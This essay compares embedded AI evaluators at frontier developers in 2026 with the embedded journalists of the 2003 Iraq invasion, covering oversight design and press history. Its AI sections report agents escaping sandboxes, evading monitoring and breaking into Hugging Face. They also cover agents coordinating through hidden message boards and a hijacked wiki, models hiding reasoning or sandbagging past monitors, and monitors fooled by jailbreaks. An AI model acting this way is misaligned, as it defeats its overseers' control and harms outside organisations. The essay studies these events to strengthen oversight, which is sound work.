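# Embedded observers at AI companies, compared with the embedded journalists of the 2003 Iraq invasion

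## How observers came to be embedded, in Iraq and in AI companies

An embedded reporter, or embed, is a journalist who lives and travels with a military unit under signed rules on what they may report. The term came into general use with the US-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, when the Pentagon let several hundred journalists accompany the invading forces. In 2026 AI developers began using the same word for outsiders they admit to their offices. An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside a developer, using some of its internal systems, to assess the company's models and how it controls them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls such people "embedded assessors". In both cases the observer depends on a host (the military unit or company being observed) for access, and accepts ground rules in exchange.

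### From press pools to embeds

The Pentagon designed the 2003 programme in reaction to the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991. In the Gulf War it had sorted reporters into pools, small groups that went forward under escort and shared their material with the colleagues left behind, while officers monitored stories and interviews. In *Leveraging the Media*, Starnes (2004), a Marine colonel who had commanded a battalion in Iraq, traces that policy back to Vietnam and describes a generation of officers who believed that the press had lost them that war. In 1990 General Colin Powell feared that coverage of a long ground offensive would turn Americans against the coming war. The military liked the pools' coverage, but reporters came home saying "never again", and the broadcaster Walter Cronkite wrote that the military seemed to be hiding something. By Starnes's account, 90 per cent of the coverage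 originated in Riyadh, the Saudi capital, and at the commander's headquarters.

From 2001, the Pentagon limited journalists' access to the battlefield in Afghanistan and instead held briefings in the United States and at its operational headquarters. Wikipedia's *Embedded journalism* describes the 2003 programme as a response to pressure from news organisations, which were unhappy with their access in Afghanistan and in the 1991 Gulf War.

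The Pentagon also had its own reasons for embedding reporters. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, could have kept the Afghan arrangement or gone back to pools. Starnes writes that Rumsfeld chose embedding because he expected news coverage to shape public opinion about the war, and because networks such as Al Jazeera could now broadcast instantly from distant places and overpower the military's own public relations. Bryan Whitman, a Pentagon official who helped write the plan, told Markisz for *Putting the Media in Soldiers Shoes* (2003) that Saddam Hussein was "a practiced liar" and that trained observers reporting in near real time could counter Iraqi disinformation. He also thought it "inescapable" that reporters who spent time with the troops would see their professionalism. Starnes, who admires the programme, calls it a propaganda tool but doesn't mean this as criticism.

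The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Guidance (PAG) on Embedding Media*, issued on 10 February 2003, defined an embed as a media representative who stays with a unit for an extended period, perhaps weeks or months. The department promised embeds "minimally restrictive" access, including to combat missions and the preparation and debriefing around them whenever possible. The unit would supply a bed, food, transport and any medical care the reporter needed, but embeds could not use their own vehicles. Commanders could not cite a reporter's safety as a reason to keep them away from combat. In return, each reporter signed the ground rules in advance, and both reporter and employer signed an agreement not to sue. A reporter who broke the rules could lose the placement immediately.

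Places went to news organisations, and each organisation decided whom to send. Freelancers could embed only if an organisation chose them as its representative. Commanders could take local newspapers and stations along while a unit prepared and deployed, but only the Pentagon's public affairs office could approve them for combat, and approval was not guaranteed. Markisz reports that 70 per cent of the places went to national American media, 20 per cent to international media, including Al Jazeera, from more than 60 countries, and 10 per cent to local and regional outlets.

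Published totals for the programme range from about 600 to 775, and they count different things. A Defense Department spokeswoman told Markisz that the Pentagon had offered more than 800 places and that 220 media organisations had filled more than 600 of them. Starnes counts over 770 journalists with coalition forces, including over 550 with ground forces. Wikipedia gives "as many as 775" reporters and photographers travelling with units at the start of the war. A coalition-wide count may include reporters with British forces, which would explain some of the gap, though neither Starnes nor Markisz addresses this.

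By any of these counts, the programme was large, but its main phase was short. Starnes puts the embeds' output at more than 6,000 stories a week at the height of the fighting, and by the end of April fewer than 40 embeds remained in Iraq. Other journalists, known as unilaterals, covered the war without attaching themselves to a unit.

### What there is to observe inside an AI developer

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic make a model in stages, which engineers call a pipeline. The first stage is training, in which software adjusts a vast set of numbers, the model's weights, to make the model better at predicting text and carrying out tasks. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Engineers save copies of the model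 during training, called checkpoints, and an early checkpoint can behave quite differently from a late one.

The company's own staff start using the model next, often well before any customer sees it, and public release comes last. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines internal use as a developer's use of models in its own research, development and operations. This includes writing code, running experiments, and training, evaluating and monitoring other models.

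Inside the company, a model often works as an agent, using software tools to run programs, search files or open network connections, and taking many steps without waiting for a person. An agent team is several agents that divide a task and pass messages to one another with limited human direction. One agent might break a research problem into parts and assign them, while others write the code and another checks the results. The raw record of this work is a large volume of transcripts and logs, and the company decides who may read them.

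A model can do harm through internal use, before any customer has access to it. In July 2026, during internal testing at OpenAI, models escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), evaded monitoring and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models, during cybersecurity tests, had reached the internet through badly configured test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

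### Testing from outside

Outside testers had mostly worked late in development, on models being prepared for release. In the usual arrangement, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, the tester sends prompts to a checkpoint through an API, an interface that lets one program query another, and studies the responses. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI dates its support for such work to the launch of GPT-4 and lists the subjects that outside groups examined for GPT-5, including deception, offensive hacking and planning laboratory work. The company reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it gave assessors both early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently testing was often done on the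 final checkpoint, shortly before release.

A tester in that position can learn a good deal about what a model can do, but not about how the company uses it. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, points out that some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment, and that many depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Its example is whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model is running, which a tester can't determine by prompting the model through an API.

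Access widened during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The developers kept the right to approve which non-public information METR disclosed.

In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single software setting caused the system to misclassify agents' activity, making monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a direct argument for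 embedding assessors.

In a second engagement, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to hand a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### The pledges of September 2026

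On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. Outsiders could not easily check such a slowdown, so he proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei offered them access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found, subject to some redaction. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

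Endorsing a slower pace did not commit the chief executives to hosting evaluators, and their support for hosting varied. Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to hosting them on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access", meaning access to systems, documents and staff similar to that of the company's own researchers. Charnock and colleagues class the statements by Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as general support only. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also posted in favour of embedding outside organisations.

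Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes a broader claim, crediting "frontier AI companies" as a group with a commitment to employee-like access. The person-by-person account is safer to rely on because it separates commitments from expressions of support.

Evaluators soon set out what they thought the promises should mean. More than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They asked that evaluators have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, candid one-to-one conversations with staff, full editorial control, and protection from retaliation for unflattering findings. The same month, Charnock and colleagues recommended continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

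### OpenAI's November agreements

The first concrete programme after the pledges was smaller than that. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would send people into the company. Two of them published accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two.

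| Assessor | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Whether models covertly work against their developer, in training, in tests and in internal use |
| METR | Unclear | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date; a later assessment of monitoring, agreed only in outline |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December 2026 | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by means the test's makers did not intend) |
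| Goodfire | Unclear | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs |

Apollo Research has the broadest brief of the four. It will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developer's controls, whether hard testing can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. METR may set its own priorities within the one training run it has been given. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, differs from the others because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. This seems right, since a consultant who reports mainly to the client is not observing on the public's behalf.

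The pilots fall short of Altman's promise, and there is little dispute about how far. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, wrote in its announcement that its access "is not comparable to" employee-like access. This statement carries more weight than a critic's complaint because Transluce negotiated the terms and had reason to speak well of them. Its staff will see a handful of models and selected tests, and they can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A fuller assessment with broader access is planned for early 2027.

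Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond the pre-approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz notes that the company presented the pilots as meeting its obligations under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments to the US government, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

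Another outside report had by then covered Anthropic. According to NPR, it raised concern about how much the company's use of AI was speeding up its model development. It is unclear whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or Microsoft had signed agreements like OpenAI's by early December.

### Setting the two side by side

Charnock and colleagues look for precedents among the inspectors who visit nuclear plants, banks and food factories. Many of those inspectors have a legal right to enter, whereas the evaluators of 2026 were invited, like the reporters of 2003. The Pentagon wanted witnesses whom the world would believe over the Iraqi information ministry, and Amodei wanted credible witnesses who could confirm that a slowdown was real.

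Embedding in Iraq involved 220 media organisations, while embedding at AI companies involves four assessors. The Pentagon let news organisations choose their reporters, whereas OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

The war and the companies raise the same three questions. The first is who controls publication. The Pentagon imposed no general review of reporters' copy, while OpenAI reads its assessors' reports before release. The second is who controls access, both at the start and after an observer has found something awkward. The third is who else is watching. In 2003 readers could compare an embedded reporter's story with one by a reporter in Iraq who was not embedded. Outside evaluators can test an AI model once it is on sale, but they have no such access to a model that its developer uses only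 internally, and must rely on public records or on insiders willing to talk.

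## The case for observing from inside by agreement

Some of a host's work can be seen only from inside. A reporter at a briefing in Riyadh could not watch a platoon clear a building, just as a customer with an account cannot watch an AI company train a model. Observers need the host's consent to see this work, and hosts attach conditions. Defenders of these agreements think an observer who accepts some limits and sees a great deal will tell the public more than one who may publish anything but has seen little.

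### What the Pentagon and the editors wanted

The Department of Defense's guidance of February 2003 gave the same strategic reason for letting reporters in as Rumsfeld and Whitman did, and added that the factual story should come out, good or bad, before others spread disinformation. Reporters can counter disinformation only if they are free to report bad news too, because audiences would otherwise treat them as spokesmen. Real access therefore served the Pentagon's own interests, which are a more reliable motive than goodwill.

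Editors mostly wanted to get their reporters to the war. In April 1992, after the Gulf War, the Pentagon adopted a statement of principles that promised open and independent reporting, but its later restrictions in Afghanistan showed that the promise could mean little in practice. Embedding let reporters travel with the troops if they accepted the ground rules, and editors could still send unilaterals, who reported independently.

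The Pentagon's public affairs office later commissioned the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government, to assess the programme. *Assessment of the DoD Embedded Media Program* (Wright, 2004) drew on interviews with 244 people, including commanders, public affairs officers, bureau chiefs and embeds. It measured the programme against three aims of the public affairs office: to dominate coverage of the war, counter disinformation, and help win support in the United States and abroad.

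Before the war, participants worried about, among other things, leaks of classified information, inaccurate stories, poor access, and friction between reporters and soldiers. The programme turned out to be strong in several of these areas. Wright credits it with timely, accurate and independent reporting, "unfettered access to information", and mutual trust between commanders and embeds. He also credits early planning and the support of senior officers.

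The failures Wright lists are mostly practical. Broadcasters needed their own vehicles, and reporters and photographers should have gone as teams. Small units learned too late about the embeds joining them, and the military had planned poorly for supplying protective equipment against chemical weapons. Air bases were hard to get into. The ground rules and the system for notifying families of casualties needed work. Wright also wanted the programme to continue into the occupation and the Pentagon to revise its "embed for life" policy, which tied a reporter to one unit.

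This verdict should be treated with some caution, because the office that ran the programme paid for the study, and the groups Wright names had either run the programme or taken part in it. Such people can say reliably whether there were too few vehicles, but they are less able to judge whether their own reporting was independent, which other researchers have tested by analysing the stories. Wright himself asks what would have happened if the war had gone badly, which cannot be learned from a short and successful invasion.

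### Apollo Research's argument

Apollo Research has made the fullest argument for placing observers inside AI companies. It wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in the conclusion, but readers can check its reasoning.

The case for observing from inside starts with internal deployment, which often comes long before release. Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model might start a "rogue deployment" inside the company, running without its developer's permission, or might "poison its successor" by tampering with the next model's training. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." OpenAI and Anthropic have had such trouble, and Meta reportedly has too. Charnock and colleagues cite an August 2026 report that one of Meta's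 models reached the internet from a badly configured test environment and compromised another company's systems.

Apollo then argues that procedures matter, because two companies running identical models could face very different risks if one watches its agents closely and responds quickly to warnings while the other doesn't. Even a developer may know little about how well its own procedures work. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which has said that it has not extensively evaluated the stages of its monitoring in which software summarises suspicious activity and people review it.

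The last part of the argument concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model capable of deception could appear benign in tests and behave differently once deployed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put awareness at 1 to 2 per cent in Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Those figures come from different models, but Charnock and colleagues cite a similar rise during the training of a single model, OpenAI's o3, from 2 per cent to more than 20. The o3 figures cover only awareness the model put into words, so they may be too low.

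Awareness of being tested also seems to change what models do. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they injected it. Test results may therefore make a model look safer than it is. Someone inside the company can look at records of ordinary work, which a model has less reason to take for a test. They can also examine early checkpoints. According to Charnock and colleagues, signs of scheming may grow during training and then disappear, because the model has stopped writing the reasoning down or has learned to word it innocently.

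The usual outside test is a weak alternative. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share one connection and soon reach its usage cap.

Apollo Research argues that detecting scheming takes skills that building models does not, and that an outside group can develop those skills and apply them at several companies. It acknowledges that a company's own researchers know their training runs far better than any visitor will. An outsider can also read confidential material and publish only the conclusion, which makes the company's safety claims more credible without revealing its methods. The arrangement works financially only if many developers take part, because one company would not support a shared pool of experts.

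### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of this argument because OpenAI has published a lot about it. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructed the early dates from OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference.

On 7 May OpenAI began a reinforcement learning run for an experimental, unreleased model. The next day it accidentally gave an agent a task that was impossible because it involved a Google Drive link and the agent had no internet access. The agent attacked Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages. The attack failed, but the agent discovered that it could write files to the server. A few days later another agent, whose task lacked a key file, left a note there asking whether anyone had it. More agents found the notes while browsing the server's file lists and began reading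 and writing messages too.

On 26 May agents got Artifactory to fetch outside web content, which gave them indirect internet access. On 11 June OpenAI started training another experimental model, which it called "highly persistent" and which could use the messages that earlier models had left. On 26 June agents exploited a zero-day, a flaw that had no fix yet, to run their own commands on the server. By 4 July they had overloaded the server and caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the compromised credentials, deleted the messages and patched the flaw.

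The attack on Hugging Face came after this clean-up. OpenAI's technical report dates it to July, during internal cybersecurity evaluations for which the company had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. While trying to solve the evaluations, agents found a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, escaped the sandbox and compromised Hugging Face's systems. An internal-only research model did much of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI discovered its responsibility almost by accident. By Willison's account, it asked for some credentials to be revoked after an internal investigation, and learned that they had already been revoked because someone had used them in the attack.

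*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first saw the event mainly as a security problem, but concluded over the following weeks that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

OpenAI also had warning well over a month before the break-in. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation run. Willison, who checked this point against the recording, describes the May activity as training rather than an evaluation.

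### Would a test of the final model have caught it?

Apollo Research says that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the incident, and the facts support this. The harm happened during the company's own testing, so a check shortly before release would have come too late. The model mainly responsible was for internal use only, and Charnock and colleagues note that such models can escape outside testing when it is triggered by a planned public release. The agents also drew on a message board full of other agents' discoveries, and a tester prompting one model through an API would have had neither the board nor the server behind it.

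The claim is weaker if it means that a final model would have shown no sign of the tendency. Charnock and colleagues describe a reward-seeking Anthropic model called "Hacker-Opus". Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in it, yet it showed a strong propensity to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Tests on a saved model can evidently reveal the tendency if the tester knows what to simulate, but building that particular test before July 2026 would have taken unusual foresight.

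Embedded evaluators also wouldn't necessarily have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's staff had more access than any evaluator is likely to get, and they saw the escapes in May and carried on. But evaluators might have noticed a gap in monitoring. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal traffic goes unmonitored, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. An evaluator assigned to list every unmonitored activity could have found the gap without predicting any attack, but would have needed a way to reach someone with the power to close it.

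### GovAI's design

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, try to describe what a serious arrangement would look like. They break it into seven questions.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, at a minimum |
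| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously, with flexible periods as a stopgap |
| When do they come? | At the developer's choice, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | If not continuous, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
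| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least quarterly |
| Who hears serious concerns? | No set person, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, or government | The senior employee, then the board; government later, where other routes have failed |

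The first row lists the paper's three priority areas. For monitoring, evaluators would check whether it covers the activity that matters, whether it recognises harm, and whether a warning reaches a reviewer in time. METR's exercise at Anthropic had already found problems with the first two. The monitors missed every call to a subagent, a helper that another agent starts. Simple jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, reliably fooled the monitors even when the monitors had been warned about the attack.

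Security controls have to hold when monitoring fails. Evaluators could instruct a capable model to try to escape from one of the company's working sandboxes and see whether and how quickly anyone notices. They could also check whether agents can obtain passwords or computing power beyond what their tasks need. Charnock and colleagues knew of no case where such an assessment had been tried, and they expect companies to be reluctant because the details of a sandbox would also help an attacker.

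Alignment is the most demanding of the three. It covers what training rewards, how models behave in use, and whether today's techniques will work on stronger models. On the last question, Charnock and colleagues suggest asking technical staff whether they expect current methods to remain reliable in three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready. The answers would be opinions, but they would come from people who know the work, and an outsider testing through an API can't get them.

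The preference for continuous assessment comes from how fast the companies change. They keep giving agents new tools and rearranging the monitoring, so a finding can go out of date in weeks. Fixed visits can also be too short. METR and Redwood Research planned two days on site at OpenAI and needed six. A known schedule gives a company time to tidy up, and if the company alone chooses when to invite evaluators, it may do so when it expects to look good. But evaluators who stay for a long time may become too close to their hosts, which is the "embed for life" problem again. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluators' non-embedded colleagues review the findings periodically. This seems reasonable, although nobody has yet tried it at an AI company for long enough to know whether it works. The November pilots whose length is known fall short of continuous assessment.

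They acknowledge the risks to a company that agrees. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets. Courts can order the release of records, as a federal court did when it made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While participation is voluntary, only the companies that let evaluators in take on these risks. Charnock and colleagues reply that the visits could also save companies money, since OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". That argument may persuade a company that has just had an accident, but it is less likely to persuade one that expects none.

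### Access and evidence

An evaluator could have a desk, a laptop and a pass to every meeting and still leave with only impressions. This worry is behind the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, which the Washington think tank Brookings published in September 2026, soon after the pledges. The article discusses how to make sure such access produces useful results. Charnock and colleagues see a related danger in announcing only that a review took place, because the public may take a company's participation as proof that its practices are sound.

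Apollo Research proposes to begin with the developer's own safety claims and then try to verify or falsify them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines the concern narrowly, as a model's propensity to subvert its developers. Concretely, do models ever try to undermine the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors? A developer, in Apollo's view, must be able to make four claims with confidence if it is to continue safely:

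1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. No model attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, someone or something would detect it.

Each claim needs different evidence, and Charnock and colleagues supply many of the methods. An evaluator can check the first claim by taking a random sample of training tasks and testing whether a model can earn reward by cheating or evading controls. Anthropic screens its tasks for such problems and admits that it did not catch every bad one in time. The evaluator can check the second claim by testing checkpoints from across the training run for tendencies that rise and then suddenly vanish.

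Testing the third claim requires searching records of real use. One genuine attempt would refute it, but even a large number of clean records cannot fully prove it, especially if some records are missing. The strength of the third claim depends on the fourth, because a search that relies on models' written reasoning will find little if the models have learned to hide that reasoning.

The fourth can be at least partly measured. METR found that monitors caught 80 per cent of bad behaviour on average when they could read a model's reasoning and 52 per cent when they could not. Training can make that reasoning unreliable as evidence. A technical error in one of Anthropic's training processes made the reward depend partly on the contents of the model's private scratchpad in 8 per cent of episodes. This could teach a model to write whatever earns a high score. OpenAI found that its Astra model,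 when prompted, could deliberately underperform on tests in ways that evaded even monitors built to catch this.

The method looks useful when applied to the events of May. An evaluator examining training incentives might have come across the impossible task of 8 May and asked what an agent was supposed to do with it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later explained what went wrong partly under the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". An evaluator examining detection would have found the gap in monitoring. Neither check depends on happening to see the agents' messages.

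This answers the objection fairly well, because it settles in advance what would count against the company. It also exposes gaps, since an evaluator who could not examine a claim has to leave it open. Apollo plans two reports from its OpenAI pilot, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Both will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

The answer works better for the evaluator than for the reader, though. Under the pilot's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects the conclusion and the reader's ability to assess it, but the reader could still have little means of checking the conclusion.

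The four claims also cover only subversion by models. A company could satisfy all of them while guarding its model weights carelessly or breaking a promise to slow down. The AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say publicly where they disagree with one another and with company staff. Its signatories describe even this as only a complement to greater public transparency and broader access for independent researchers outside the companies.

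## The case for observing from outside

An observer who needs nothing from the host can investigate what the host would rather keep hidden, and can publish without asking permission. The unilaterals, journalists who covered the 2003 invasion without embedding in military units, worked this way, and several were killed while doing so.

### Where a unilateral could go

An embed went where the unit went and mostly met Iraqis when the soldiers did. A unilateral reporter chose the destination, hired a car and an interpreter, and could stay in a town after the tanks had left to ask residents what had happened. Unilaterals also had no placement to lose, and they owed soldiers no favors because they didn't depend on them for food, transport or protection.

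Anthony Shadid, an Arabic-speaking reporter for the *Washington Post*, spent the invasion in Baghdad interviewing families during the bombing. No American unit could have taken a reporter to those families before the city fell. Shadid won the 2004 Pulitzer Prize for international reporting for conveying the voices of Iraqis. Researchers later found that embedded and unilateral reporters' stories differed in content, but the clearest difference was in whom the reporters could reach.

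Some support for this view comes from the army itself. *Perspectives on Embedded Media*, the Army War College collection by Ferrell, Marye and colleagues that includes Starnes's paper, concedes in its foreword that television embeds were "reporting in a vacuum" and could get no perspective on what they were showing. In the same volume, Ferrell, a lieutenant colonel, writes that reporters in Vietnam could go almost anywhere if they accepted voluntary rules, and that the military recorded only nine violations during the war. He also admits that the official daily briefings often didn't match what these reporters had seen in the field. His admission is more credible because he criticizes some of the coverage that followed, calling the reporting of the 1968 Tet offensive misleading.

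Ferrell also describes the 1983 invasion of Grenada, when the military controlled entry completely. The US government kept all journalists out for two days. On the third day it let in a pool of 15, out of nearly 700 waiting in Barbados.

Some unilaterals still had a host, however. Reporters in Baghdad before 9 April 2003 needed Iraqi visas and worked with minders from the information ministry, which could expel them. Those who drove north from Kuwait had no minders, but they also had no protection.

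### Killed, detained and turned back

Terry Lloyd, a correspondent for the British broadcaster ITN, covered the invasion without being embedded. On 22 March 2003 his team of four was travelling near Basra in two vehicles marked as television cars when American and Iraqi forces began firing at each other. Lloyd and the interpreter, Hussein Osman, died. The cameraman Fred Nérac disappeared, and only Daniel Demoustier survived. At the inquest in Oxford in 2006, the coroner found that Iraqi fire had wounded Lloyd and that an American bullet had then struck him in the head while he was in a minibus carrying casualties away. The verdict was unlawful killing. British prosecutors decided in 2008 that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone.

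On 8 April an American tank on a bridge in Baghdad fired a shell at the Palestine Hotel, where about a hundred journalists were staying. The shell killed Taras Protsyuk, a Reuters cameraman, and José Couso of the Spanish channel Telecinco. The same day an American air strike on Al Jazeera's Baghdad office killed the reporter Tareq Ayyoub. Al Jazeera had given the Pentagon the building's coordinates before the war.

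*Permission to Fire*, the Committee to Protect Journalists' May 2003 investigation of the hotel shelling, concluded that the attack was avoidable but not deliberate. Senior officers knew that the hotel was full of journalists, but the tank's crew apparently did not. Some of the best evidence came from two embedded journalists who had been listening to the unit's radio traffic. Journalists in the hotel could report seeing no one fire from it, but only someone with the unit could report what the soldiers had believed. The US army's own inquiry found that the troops had acted properly.

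Four embeds died during the invasion. An Iraqi missile killed Julio Anguita Parrado of *El Mundo* and Christian Liebig of the German magazine *Focus* at a brigade headquarters. Michael Kelly of *The Atlantic* died when a military vehicle went into a canal, and David Bloom of NBC died of a blood clot. Over the same weeks, at least nine journalists and media staff outside the programme died violently, counting Nérac. Six have already been named. The other three were Paul Moran, an Australian cameraman killed by a car bomb; Kaveh Golestan, a photographer working for the BBC who stepped on a mine; and Kamaran Abdurazaq Muhamed, a BBC translator killed when an American aircraft bombed the wrong convoy.

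Nobody has a reliable count of the unilaterals in Iraq, so we can't calculate a death rate from these figures. But American fire killed at least five of the nine unilaterals who died, and none of the four embeds. So much of the extra danger came from the army that embeds travelled with. An embed's unit knew the reporter was there, but a tank crew looking at a distant balcony could mistake a camera for a weapon.

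In late March US military police detained four other unilaterals, the Israelis Dan Scemama and Boaz Bismuth and the Portuguese Luis Castro and Victor Silva, who had been following the advance in their own vehicles. The soldiers suspected them of spying, held them for about two days and sent them back to Kuwait. Castro said soldiers had beaten him. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation in Paris, accused coalition forces of treating unilaterals with contempt, and reporters complained that troops had turned them back at the border and on the roads to Basra. The Pentagon never banned independent reporting, but this treatment made embedding look like the sensible choice.

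### Gaza since 2023

Israel went further after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the start of the war in Gaza. It has refused to let foreign journalists enter the territory independently, and has instead offered them short visits under army escort. CNN has said that the army required it to submit its footage for review as a condition of these visits, although the channel kept editorial control of its reports. In December 2023 the CNN correspondent Clarissa Ward entered without the army by travelling with staff of an Emirati field hospital, but few foreign reporters had that chance.

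The Foreign Press Association, which represents international media in Israel and the Palestinian territories, asked Israel's Supreme Court to open the border. The court rejected its first petition in January 2024 on security grounds. The association filed another that September, and the government obtained repeated postponements. In January 2026, three months into a ceasefire, the government told the court it wanted to keep the ban, again citing security.

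Palestinian journalists living in Gaza have done most of the independent reporting, including for large international news agencies. By the end of August 2025, the Committee to Protect Journalists had counted more than 190 journalists and media workers killed in the war, nearly all of them Palestinian. Shutting out foreign unilaterals left this reporting, and nearly all the danger, to local journalists, who could not leave and whose accounts Israel often disputes.

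Foreign editors covering Gaza can compare escorted visits only with the work of local colleagues, who are under fire. Any arrangement in which observers can enter only at the host's invitation risks a similar problem.

### What outsiders can find out about an AI company

Anyone with an account can test a model that is on sale. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and began printing passages from its training data, some with people's contact details. The team extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages and spent about $200 on queries. They told OpenAI about the problem and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

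Company documents are also useful, especially when compared with executives' public statements. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", meaning a race to build models whose reasoning nobody can check. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's white paper describes as harder to monitor. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral critic, but anyone can make the same comparison.

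The most striking outside work of 2026 was an investigation by Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher and former trader. In late August, while searching the web for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents, they found more than 15,000 edits to DSEWiki, a German-language site for programmers, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*, which relied on Reuters. Agents had turned parts of the site into a forum. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* adds that they exchanged answers to their tasks and ways around sandbox restrictions, and reportedly made backup pages so their messages would survive a moderator's deletions.

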